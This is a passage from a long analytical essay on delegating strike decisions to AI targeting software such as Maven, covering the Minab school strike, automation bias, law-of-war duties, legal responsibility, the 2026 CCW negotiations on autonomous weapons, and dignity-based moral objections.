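Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. They seem to have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence had been checked, but the software wasn't doing that check. This is an unusual form of automation bias, since nobody has reported that Maven made a false recommendation about the school. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

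Speed and staff cuts made the mistake harder to catch. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut those teams heavily. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one before officials restored a few posts.

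The same article relays a more damaging claim from CNN, that the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review, and senior commanders approved some of those strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Bloomberg's account could also be true, because a general warning about old records may not have revealed that this building had become a school. But if CNN is right, the machine's warning was correct and people overrode it.

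Minab therefore gives some support to Arkin's side. A standing order that barred strikes on any target whose record was marked as outdated would have stopped a machine, which wouldn't break the rule out of impatience. The commanders went ahead despite the warnings in February. But commanders also write the standing order, and the same ones could have left that rule out. Without it, the software would have relied on the database entry, "Revolutionary Guard facility", and launched the missiles on schedule.

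Public evidence suggests that Maven sped up the work and gave some of its users false confidence, but it doesn't show that Maven chose the school or that a recognition model misidentified it. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have already found some anomalies. Such a check might have prevented the strike, and people would still make the decision.

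### Whether weak approval should go or be strengthened

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). People who agree about this problem can still disagree about how to fix it.

A supporter of delegation can argue that removing a weak check loses little. If officers approve nearly everything after a glance, the software already makes most of the decisions, and the approval mainly provides reassurance. It would then be more honest to admit this and spend the money on testing the software. Research on vigilance strengthens this argument. If people check less carefully as software becomes more reliable, even extensive training may not keep them alert for an error that comes once in 10,000 cases.

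Most researchers on automation bias draw the other conclusion. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risk comes more from people over-relying on machines than from autonomy itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and air defence systems, and recommends better training, design and procedures. Some of the remedies are simple. Analysts could label an object before they see the software's label, and commanders could see the age of each piece of intelligence next to the button that approves the strike.

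In the launcher example, software with a false alarm rate of 1 percent wrongly marks 99 vehicles. A careful reviewer prevents about 89 of those strikes but loses five launchers. At 0.01 percent, the software wrongly marks only about one vehicle, so the same reviewer loses five launchers to prevent roughly one wrong strike. A commander might reasonably decide that this trade isn't worth making if each launcher could fire at a city. The case for removing human approval therefore gets stronger as the software gets more accurate. A reviewer's carelessness is a much weaker reason to remove it, because removing a careless reviewer would leave all 99 false alarms in place.

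How much approval can improve depends mostly on how much time the officer has. Delay hardly matters for buildings, so a force that reviews them in seconds does so by choice and could take longer. For the launcher on the public road, an officer may have only a minute, and *f* might stay low even after good training. For targets of that kind, a tested machine could eventually do better without the officer.

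Even a force that wants to delegate firing decisions to software has a reason to strengthen human approval first, because a careful reviewer's rejections are one of the best sources of information about what the software gets wrong. If an officer rejects a tanker that the software mistook for a launcher and writes down why, engineers can look for other tankers in the data. If officers approve everything, strikes on tankers are recorded as successful strikes on launchers until someone on the ground reports otherwise. Corrections can be slow. After a strike in Kabul, the Pentagon took 19 days to admit that it had killed an aid worker and nine members of his family.

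## Meeting the law of war and settling who is responsible

Even if testing eventually shows that software picks missile launchers out of traffic better than a hurried officer does, its strikes could still be unlawful, and someone would have to answer for one that killed a busload of people. Lawyers disagree about when a strike delegated to software is lawful and who would answer for a bad one. Governments spent much of 2026 trying to agree on rules.

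### The duties of people who plan an attack

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts distinction, proportionality and some of its other rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Iran hasn't ratified the protocol either, so customary law, rather than the protocol, bound both sides in the 2026 war.

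Article 48 contains the duty of distinction, and Article 52 defines the military objectives that armies may attack. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes to the fighting, and if destroying it brings a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A missile launcher can meet the first condition by its nature, whereas a bus can meet it by its use, but only while it carries soldiers.

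The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian guardian of the law of war, uses the example of such a bus to argue for a limit on autonomous weapons. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends that these weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. (The CCW is a treaty on conventional weapons under which governments discuss autonomous weapons.) This limit suits what sensors can do, because they recognise an object's type better than its use.

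When attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to treat the person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. Neither article gives a percentage. An officer can feel sure enough without a number, but software needs a threshold, so somebody has to specify in writing how much confidence is enough, such as 90 or 99 percent. The law doesn't demand certainty, but a commander who signs an order with a 90 percent threshold has accepted in writing that one strike in ten may hit the wrong target, and would have trouble claiming afterwards that there had been no doubt.

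Article 51 forbids disproportionate attacks and attacks with weapons that can't be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects can't be limited. Article 57 requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. They must verify the target, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. A commander who delegates the decision to fire keeps all these duties, and the dispute is over whether a person can carry them out in advance.

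Proportionality is the hardest rule to apply in advance because it requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. Software can estimate the harm from the number of people nearby and the size of the blast, but the advantage depends on the state of the war. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city brings far more advantage than destroying the same launcher an hour before a ceasefire, and an image of the launcher doesn't show the difference.

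A commander can avoid most of this problem by forbidding any strike when the sensors detect a civilian within the blast radius. A strike that is expected to harm nobody can't be excessive, so the system has to recognise civilians rather than weigh harm to them against the value of the target. The force gives up some strikes that the law would allow. The expected harm also never reaches zero, because sensors miss people. If there is a 5 percent chance that ten people are inside a barn next to a targeted launcher, and half of them would die, the expected number of deaths is 0.25. A military lawyer would probably accept that for a launcher, but someone still has to estimate the 5 percent.

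### A strike authorised at noon and carried out at six

At noon a commander orders the system to destroy any mobile launcher that appears in a valley before dawn. Drones have watched the valley all morning and seen nobody. At four o'clock, families fleeing a nearby town stop beside the road for the night. At six a launcher drives out from under the trees and parks 50 metres from them. The system identifies it correctly and fires, and 30 civilians die.

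Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that the law doesn't require a person to decide at the moment of firing. On this view, a commander who activates a system within known limits has made the legal judgement, much like an officer who launches a cruise missile an hour before it hits. The law assesses commanders on the information reasonably available when they decided, as Britain and several other states formally stated when they ratified the protocol. So the noon order was lawful unless the commander should have foreseen that civilians would come.

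Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the law already assumes human judgement in each decision to kill. Lawyers who share this view say a person must assess proportionality near the time of each attack. They can cite the words "circumstances ruling at the time" and the duty to suspend an attack, which is pointless if nobody could notice a change in circumstances. The strike was unlawful by this standard because nobody weighed the 30 civilians against the launcher.

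Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one attack. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which could mean each missile or the whole operation. Several states have said they assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, which supports Schmitt and Thurnher's position. But Article 51 forbids bombardments that treat clearly separate targets in a town as a single objective. A system that aims at each target separately doesn't break that rule, though the rule suggests the drafters wanted separate assessments where many civilians live. An order could pass for a single attack if it covered one missile battery in one valley for one night, but not if it covered a whole country for a month.

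The case of the families in the valley shows a weakness in the argument for judging at activation. A drone recorded them at four o'clock. If the duty to suspend begins only when a person learns of the change, a force could escape the duty by leaving nobody at the screen. But Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and an order with no arrangement for noticing new arrivals is hard to reconcile with that. The commander therefore seems to have broken the law at noon, by issuing an order that would run for up to 18 hours without a fresh check.

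Strictly requiring a human judgement close in time to each strike would forbid a ship's gun from firing by itself at a missile seven seconds away, which hardly anybody wants. It would also cast doubt on every long-range missile. Defenders of the requirement need to say how close in time the judgement must be, and the obvious answer is that it depends on how fast the facts change.

If groups of civilians arrive at a place λ times an hour on average, the chance that at least one group has arrived in the *t* hours since the last check is roughly 1 − e^(−λt). The rates below are invented for illustration, but a force could measure real ones from its drone recordings.

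| Place | Arrivals per hour | Chance that civilians have arrived by six | Time until the chance reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.001 | 0.6% | 10 hours |
| Remote valley | 0.02 | 11% | 30 minutes |
| Public road | 2 | Nearly 100% | 18 seconds |

A judgement made at noon could reasonably last all afternoon at sea, but in the valley it was out of date by half past twelve if the commander wanted to keep the risk below 1 percent. The model assumes a steady rate of arrivals, but refugees don't arrive steadily, so an order should also lapse when there is news of an evacuation nearby.

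On the public road, human approval can go out of date too. If a missile takes nearly seven minutes to arrive, there is about a 20 percent chance that civilians will turn up after the commander approves the strike. Their arrival doesn't automatically make the strike unlawful, because harming the people in one passing car may not be excessive when the launcher is about to hit a city. But someone has to keep checking for civilians, and a program that does so just before launch and again during the flight may fulfil that duty better than an officer who has moved on to the next strike. As with the hospital at Kunduz, this is a reason to let machines stop a strike, which is less controversial than letting them start one.

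### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by the article but reviews its weapons under its own policy. States don't have to publish these reviews.

The reviewers would first have to decide what to review, because Maven itself has no warhead. *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft from the GGE on LAWS, the governmental experts who discuss autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva. It describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Maven and the launchers it commands would together fit that description, which closes the gap that Tan found in the Pentagon's definitions.

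On September 4, 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, explained his reading of a later version. According to a United Nations transcript, which was made by speech recognition and is not an official record, he said the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it to do. Read literally, that could cover Maven and its launchers even while a commander approves every target, if the software could run without the approval. He also distinguished a particular formation that the staff have chosen themselves from a class of targets from which the system chooses. A system given a standing order against "any mobile launcher" counts as autonomous under that distinction, as it does under the Pentagon's directive.

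A legal review is only as reliable as the test results behind it, and those go out of date with each software update. Governments haven't agreed how much change should trigger a new review. France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems as unfinished work in September, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If every update required a full review, a model updated every 90 days would need four a year. Reviewers could instead approve a weapon for as long as its retested error rates stayed within stated limits. A new kind of target, a new terrain or a larger number of simultaneous strikes would reopen the review.

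Passing a review doesn't make any particular strike lawful. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal and expected use, but a commander can still use an approved weapon in a place where the strike would be unlawful.

### Crimes, mistakes and the people behind them

A commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is a war criminal. Responsibility is harder to settle for strikes that nobody intended, such as a missile that hits a tanker full of drinking water and kills the driver.

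Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, holds military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control. The commander must have known about the crimes, or in the circumstances should have known, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule, called command responsibility, fits delegation to software badly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and software can't commit one. The rule would still apply if, say, a staff officer lowered the confidence threshold to hit more targets, knowing this would kill civilians, and the commander knew and did nothing to stop it.

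Prosecutors could also charge the commander directly for launching the attack, but the required mental state is an obstacle. Article 30 generally requires a person to mean to cause a result or to be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Article 8 makes a disproportionate attack a crime only if the attacker knows that the harm will be clearly excessive. Judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty, which excludes carelessness and probably most conscious risk-taking. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, by contrast, accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians.

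If a system errs once in 1,000 strikes and a force plans 13,000, the chance of no wrong strike is about two in a million. The commander is therefore virtually certain that some driver will die by mistake, but not that it will happen in any particular attack. A court would probably judge each attack separately and find no crime, as it would if officers made the same number of honest mistakes.

A commander's legal position changes once a mistake comes to light. A commander who learns that the model mistakes a certain type of tanker truck for a launcher, and leaves the order running, knows that the system will strike the next one that drives past. Quick reporting of errors therefore protects civilians, because it lets commanders stop the strikes and makes it possible to prosecute those who don't.

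The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the Rome Statute, so for most of the armies in question, any prosecution would have to come from their own courts. There is already a large gap in responsibility for human mistakes, whatever autonomous weapons would add to it. The US military disciplined 16 people after the attack on the hospital in Kunduz but charged none with a crime, explaining that they had not meant to hit a hospital. It punished nobody for the 2021 strike in Kabul.

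States are easier to hold responsible in principle. Under the general rules of international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and Article 91 of the protocol makes a party that breaks its rules liable to pay compensation. If American forces fire a missile under American orders, the United States is responsible for the strike no matter who or what chose the target. But the state owes compensation only if it broke a rule, and an honest, reasonable mistake may not break one. The tanker driver's family would also struggle to find a court to hear their claim. American law bars claims over the combat activities of the armed forces in wartime, and American courts tend to shield contractors that built what the government specified.

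### Sparrow's argument and its critics

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the worry about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). He assumes that fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. The AI does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would slow the advance, and not because of a malfunction.

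Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong people, and a system that learns from experience will do things they couldn't predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander sent the machine out, but couldn't control whom it attacked if it really chooses its own targets. The machine can't be blamed either, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong because it would be unfair to hold any of the three responsible.

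The most direct reply is that the commander controlled whether to take the risk. Officers already answer for sending out frightened 19-year-olds whose choices they can't predict in detail. Sparrow anticipates this comparison and answers that soldiers can be blamed for their own crimes, so responsibility for those crimes doesn't disappear. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that responsibility wouldn't disappear with machines either. Military organisations already divide it among the people who plan, equip and command an operation, and they could do the same for a robot.

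*Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, disputes the premise that using a weapon is wrong if nobody can be blamed for the deaths it causes. It compares weapons to bridges, which engineers build to a standard that tolerates a very small rate of collapse. If a bridge meets a sensible standard and still collapses, there may be nobody to blame, but people don't conclude that building bridges is wrong. For weapons, a government would set the tolerated failure rate, engineers would be responsible for meeting it, and commanders for using the weapon only where that rate holds.

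The comparison with a bridge works for part of what a delegated Maven would do. Sparrow's aircraft has reasons of its own, while a recognition model that marks launchers has an error rate that testers can measure. A commander can read that rate before signing the order, and can fairly be held responsible for accepting it. The comparison is weaker for civilians on the other side. People who drive over a bridge benefit from it and, in a democracy, have some say over the safety standard, whereas the tanker driver gained nothing and was never asked. If a government tolerates one wrong strike in 1,000, the people harmed are foreigners who can't vote it out.

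Sparrow is more convincing about software that reasons about intent. Suppose a language model concludes from thousands of messages that a convoy is carrying ammunition. Its failures may follow no pattern that anybody could have tested for, so a commander who relies on it would be accepting a risk of unknown size. A commander who does that for no good reason may be at fault, but it's harder to say exactly what they agreed to.

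Militaries may also try to solve the problem by picking a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. An officer who has six seconds to veto each of 40 simultaneous strikes would be in that position. The officer would be responsible on paper, but the unfairness that Sparrow describes would remain.

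### Paying for harm without proving a crime

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons even when no person acted with criminal intent. A tort is a civil wrong, and the usual remedy is money rather than punishment. Under domestic tort law, people can be compensated for harm even if nobody deserves prison. In many countries, for example, a company that stores explosives must pay for the damage if they blow up, however careful it was.

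The main attractions of her proposal are that victims get compensation without having to prove what a commander knew, which outsiders could hardly ever do, and that states gain a reason to buy better systems and use them less recklessly. States would pay for every error, not only those a prosecutor can attribute to a particular person.

The strength of that incentive depends on how much the military pays for each death. After Kunduz, the American military paid the families about $6,000 for each person killed, or roughly $252,000 for 42 deaths. A single Tomahawk missile costs around $2 million. A programme manager would therefore see no financial reason to spend millions on halving the error rate. At $1 million a death, the same attack would have cost $42 million in compensation, and that spending could make financial sense.

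Crootof means payment to work alongside criminal law, which would still apply to deliberate and perhaps reckless attacks. The objection that rich states could buy permission to kill by mistake is therefore weaker than it would be if payment replaced prosecution. A more serious problem is that states would have to agree to the scheme. They have shown little interest in a court that could order them to pay, and without one the attacker decides how much to offer. A state could still adopt the principle in its own law, for its own weapons, and pay claims through a body that it can't overrule.

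### What a delegated strike would need

Each gap in the law suggests a condition that a force should meet before it delegates any decision to fire. The conditions below go beyond current law, and the author proposes them as the minimum.

Because so many people shape a delegated strike, one named commander should sign the standing order. The order should state its limits on targets, area, duration and number of strikes, as well as the confidence threshold, the measured error rate and the maximum age of information about civilians. The commander must have seen the test results and be free to refuse. Someone on duty must also be able to stop the system, or the commander would only be a scapegoat. Others, including an engineer who hid a failed test, would still answer for their own actions.

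The force should record every strike and every strike the system considered but rejected. Each record should include the sensor images, the model version, its score, the time of the last check for civilians, and any warnings and who saw them. Without these records, nobody can show what a commander knew. Central Command has already been unable to tell which of its 2024 strikes in Iraq used AI. Neither the unit that fired nor the contractor that built the software should hold the only copy.

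A body outside both the command that gave the order and the company that supplied the software should investigate. It should have to open a case whenever anyone, including people on the ground, makes a credible claim, since the man who lost an arm at Barisha had his claim rejected by the military that had fired at him. The investigation also needs a deadline, because the standing order stays suspended until the cause is known. A slow inquiry would either leave the force unable to fire under that order or tempt it to resume firing without an answer.

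People whom the system harms by mistake should receive compensation without having to prove fault, at rates set before the war begins. The families of those it kills would then have a claim even when the test results were good, the order was lawful and the commander did everything right.

A force could, and probably should, also apply these conditions to strikes that people approve. They matter more when the decision to fire is delegated, because the stored record is then often the only evidence, whereas a human commander can be questioned about what he saw and why he fired. In a joint appeal published by the ICRC in August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president warned that responsibility for errors would become harder to establish.

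### What governments agreed in September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they first held expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and decided in 2016 to set up a group of governmental experts, which they have reconvened every year since. At the 2021 review conference, most states wanted to start negotiating binding rules. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this.

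The experts made more progress in 2026. On September 4, after three years and 30 days of formal meetings, they adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument, which Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called a positive signal at a time of growing polarization. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and confirm that the law of war applies to it. They combine prohibitions with regulations, require control and human judgement, and include measures on testing, risk and accountability.

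The states weakened the text to reach consensus. In the final week the chair dropped one paragraph altogether. He explained in the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some states rejected the word "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have diluted duties they already have. He also changed a requirement to ensure that a system's behaviour is understood into a requirement that it can be understood. This change matters a lot for commanders, because a system can be understandable even if nobody has explained it to them.

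An earlier September draft included the ability to deactivate a system and an assurance that only a human can change its targets and mission limits. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep both. The following week, France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the elements still missing. Two provisions that the ICRC considers critical are also missing. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other, which the drafters had already removed, would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature.

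The elements don't settle the case of the noon order either. Italy's delegate said that people exercise human judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which could include signing a standing order six hours before the strike. Türkiye, which hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that the text doesn't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A state that wants a fresh judgement shortly before each attack can point to the words "human judgement" in the same document. Consensus was possible partly because both sides can accept the wording.

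### The mandate to 2028

In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument on autonomous weapons. Such resolutions don't create law, and the decision lay with the CCW's review conference in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

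The campaigners did not get what they wanted. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that negotiators talked until after four in the morning on November 21, after Russian procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week. They gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the conference settled on the verb "develop" because some delegations refused "negotiate".

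The Turkish broadcaster A News reports that the experts are to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take. It could become a binding protocol or remain a political declaration. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to A News.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as other governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. If they did so through the General Assembly or on their own, no single state could block them. The states most likely to build a system like a delegated Maven would probably stay out. A treaty can still influence outsiders by making a weapon disreputable, but the effect has limits. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which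 had never joined.

### Which fire decisions each position would allow

No government has stated its position in terms of the four classes of fire decision, so the following is an interpretation of what each has said.

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't predict, but not all autonomous weapons. In an interview with the news agency AFP, reproduced in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, the head of its weapons unit, Laurent Gisel, said the risks of automatic missile defence at sea are relatively limited, because the missiles have identifiable signatures and few civilians are around. He also warned about munitions that hunt for radars, since a radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians use.

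The ICRC's position on the launcher on the public road is less clear. The limit it proposed in August would allow a strike on a purpose-built launcher, because that is military by nature, but not on a commercial lorry carrying missiles. However, its 2021 recommendation to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians would rule out both strikes.

The United States opposes binding rules for now. In September its delegate asked for more detailed work on how existing law applies and for voluntary exchanges on what states do in practice. If existing law is enough, no class of fire decision is ruled out in advance, and an American commander could delegate any that met the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Russia's delegate went further, saying he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce harm and wanted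 each state to choose its own methods of human control.

China's position is less clear. In 2021 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. But a Chinese working paper from 2022 defined unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly, as lethal systems that no human can influence or stop, that kill indiscriminately and that evolve by learning on their own. A version of Maven that decided when to fire but had an off switch would not meet that definition. In September 2026 the Chinese delegate said only that China supports the continuous development of rules and a mandate that everybody can accept.

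More than 95 states spoke in favour of a binding treaty at the conference, according to the Stop Killer Robots coalition. They don't all want the same treaty. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban systems that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

| Position | Incoming missiles and drones | Military vehicles or ships in areas without civilians | Mobile targets among civilian traffic | People and buildings in towns |
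|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes, with limits | Yes, with limits | Doubtful for launchers; no for ordinary vehicles | No for people and most buildings |
| Treaty campaigners | Yes, if people can control the system | Probably, with limits | Probably not | No for people; probably not for buildings |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the strike meets existing law | Yes, if the strike meets existing law |
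| Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes, with controls that Russia chooses | Yes, with controls that Russia chooses |
| China | Yes | Yes | Apparently, if people can stop the system | Apparently, if people can stop the system |

The treaty talks are therefore stuck because governments disagree about mobile targets in traffic and people in towns, not about missile defence or strikes in empty areas. Maven would gain most from delegation when the targets are mobile and in traffic, and no test can yet show that a machine decides well about people in towns.

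The disagreement could affect Maven even if the United States never signs an agreement. NATO bought its own version of the system in 2025, and American strikes often rely on allies' bases, satellites and intelligence. Under international law, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit an act that would be unlawful for both. An ally that accepted the ICRC's limits as binding would at least have to ask how its data would be used before sharing it with a system that fires under a standing order.

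## Moral objections that better performance would not answer

Some philosophers and lawyers think it would be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if testing lowered its error rate and a signed order settled who is responsible for a bad strike.

Their arguments are easier to judge against an example. Suppose a force fights a militia for a year in a valley where 100,000 civilians live. If officers approve every strike, its missiles kill 1,000 fighters and 100 civilians. A new system working under a standing order would kill the same 1,000 fighters and only 50 civilians, but no person would judge any individual target. No test has shown that a machine performs this well against people, but the example assumes that it does and that a named commander answers for the order. Any remaining objection therefore can't be about accuracy or a gap in responsibility.

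### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, was the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he asks whether it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, even if they obey the law of war and save lives on average. If it is, he writes, no level of technical competence can justify using them. His question applies to enemy fighters as well as civilians, so it includes all 1,050 deaths in the valley.

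Heyns's premise is that whoever decides to kill must deliberate about each life lost and take responsibility for it. He says machines can't do this because they have neither morality nor mortality, and concludes that they should not have the power of life and death over people. He mentions a comparison of weapons that make this decision to a mechanised pesticide, which treats people as vermin. Later writers usually describe the objection using the word "dignity", which Heyns doesn't use in this passage. They mean that each person has a worth that others must take into account before killing them.

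Asaro argues that the law of war requires human judgement, and he also makes a moral case for it by comparing killing in war with a trial. He sees due process as the right to have a person consider whether a rule fits your case. A program can apply a rule but can't question whether the rule is appropriate. Since killing someone overrides their most basic right, he argues, a person must judge each use of lethal force, even if a program makes measurably fewer mistakes. Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine can make these decisions well from the moral question of whether it should make them at all.

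One reply is that people in war rarely get this treatment anyway. Gunners who shell a trench ten kilometres away don't know who is in it, and a soldier killed in an ambush gets no hearing. Amanda Sharkey concludes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2018) that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too. She advises critics not to rely on dignity alone.

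The comparison with artillery shows that nobody has to judge each person, but someone may still have to judge each attack. The officer who orders the shelling has decided that this trench holds enemy soldiers now, whereas the commander in the valley has decided about people whom nobody has yet seen. That is more like laying a mine, and Heyns counts the ban on landmines as support for his position.

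Another reply is that people have a stronger interest in surviving than in who makes the decision. Each civilian in the valley has a 1 in 1,000 risk of being killed if the officers decide and a 1 in 2,000 risk if the system does, so most would presumably choose the system. Robert Sparrow doubts that such a preference justifies much. His *Robots and Respect* (2016) discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. He calls their consent coerced because they had done nothing to cause the war and could choose only between two ways of being put at risk.

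Sparrow is right that the preference doesn't justify the attacks, but if the force will attack anyway, the preference is still good evidence about which method treats the civilians worse. The reply doesn't apply to the 1,000 fighters, who die either way. It may not satisfy all the civilians either, because the 50 the system kills may not all be among the 100 the officers would have killed. If the software mistakes a shovel for a rifle, it may kill a farmer any officer would have spared. His family can complain that no person checked the target, though the families of people whom officers killed by mistake could complain just as reasonably that the force hadn't used the better system.

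Heyns also objects to measuring machines against the legal minimum, because people sometimes do better than that. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* makes the same point about mercy, which can lead a soldier not to kill even when killing is permissible. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell didn't shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The shot would have been lawful, and a system built to follow the law would have fired. The assumption that officers and machine kill the same number of fighters may therefore make the machine look better than it is. The difference is probably small for Maven, though, because a commander at a headquarters seldom sees the people targeted in that much detail.

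### Respect between enemies

Sparrow looks for an objection that would hold even if robots chose targets reliably, as he thinks they may be able to against ships, tanks and aircraft in a limited area. He takes his main premise from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in *War and Massacre* (1972) that people must treat even their enemies as persons. On this view, a soldier who attacks an enemy must do so because of something about that enemy, such as his being a combatant, and must stop if it is no longer true. When a machine chooses the target, nobody seems to be responding to the enemy in this way, so the killing would be disrespectful however accurate it was.

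Sparrow himself gives the best reply, which is to treat the robot as a tool, so that the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually doesn't know who is there, and when soldiers lay a mine, it isn't yet settled who will step on it. If respect is possible with those weapons, it should be possible with a robot. He adds that the comparison may only make people more uneasy about mines.

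*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* tries to find a moral difference between the robot and the cruise missile. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that soldiers on both sides accept a kind of contract, in which each gives up the right not to be attacked by other human beings but keeps that right against machines. They say a machine can't understand the value of a life, so an officer can't pass the permission to kill on to it. This explains why a soldier might accept being shot by an enemy but object to being selected as a target by software. But conscripts never agreed to any contract. It's also unclear why soldiers who did agree would have kept their right against machines, especially if a machine is less likely to shoot them after they surrender.

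Sparrow's solution is that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no pain, yet it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt for his humanity. Sparrow thinks widespread revulsion at killer robots shows that people understand their use in the same way. An officer who sends one would then have a relationship with the people it kills, but a disrespectful one. He admits that this makes the case against the robots weaker than critics would like, but he thinks it is still strong enough to justify a treaty.

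This argument is consistent with accepting cruise missiles, because people can accept one weapon and reject a similar one. Its weakness is that it depends on conventions, which change. If the public got used to weapons that choose their own targets, as it got used to submarines and bombers, the disrespect would disappear even though the weapons were doing the same thing. The argument also holds only if people are revolted by the lack of human judgement. If they mainly fear that robots will shoot the wrong people, halving civilian deaths would answer that fear.

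### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that programmers can't reduce moral judgement to rules, which is largely a claim about performance. The other is that a machine can't act for the right reasons, which would apply even if it always chose correctly.

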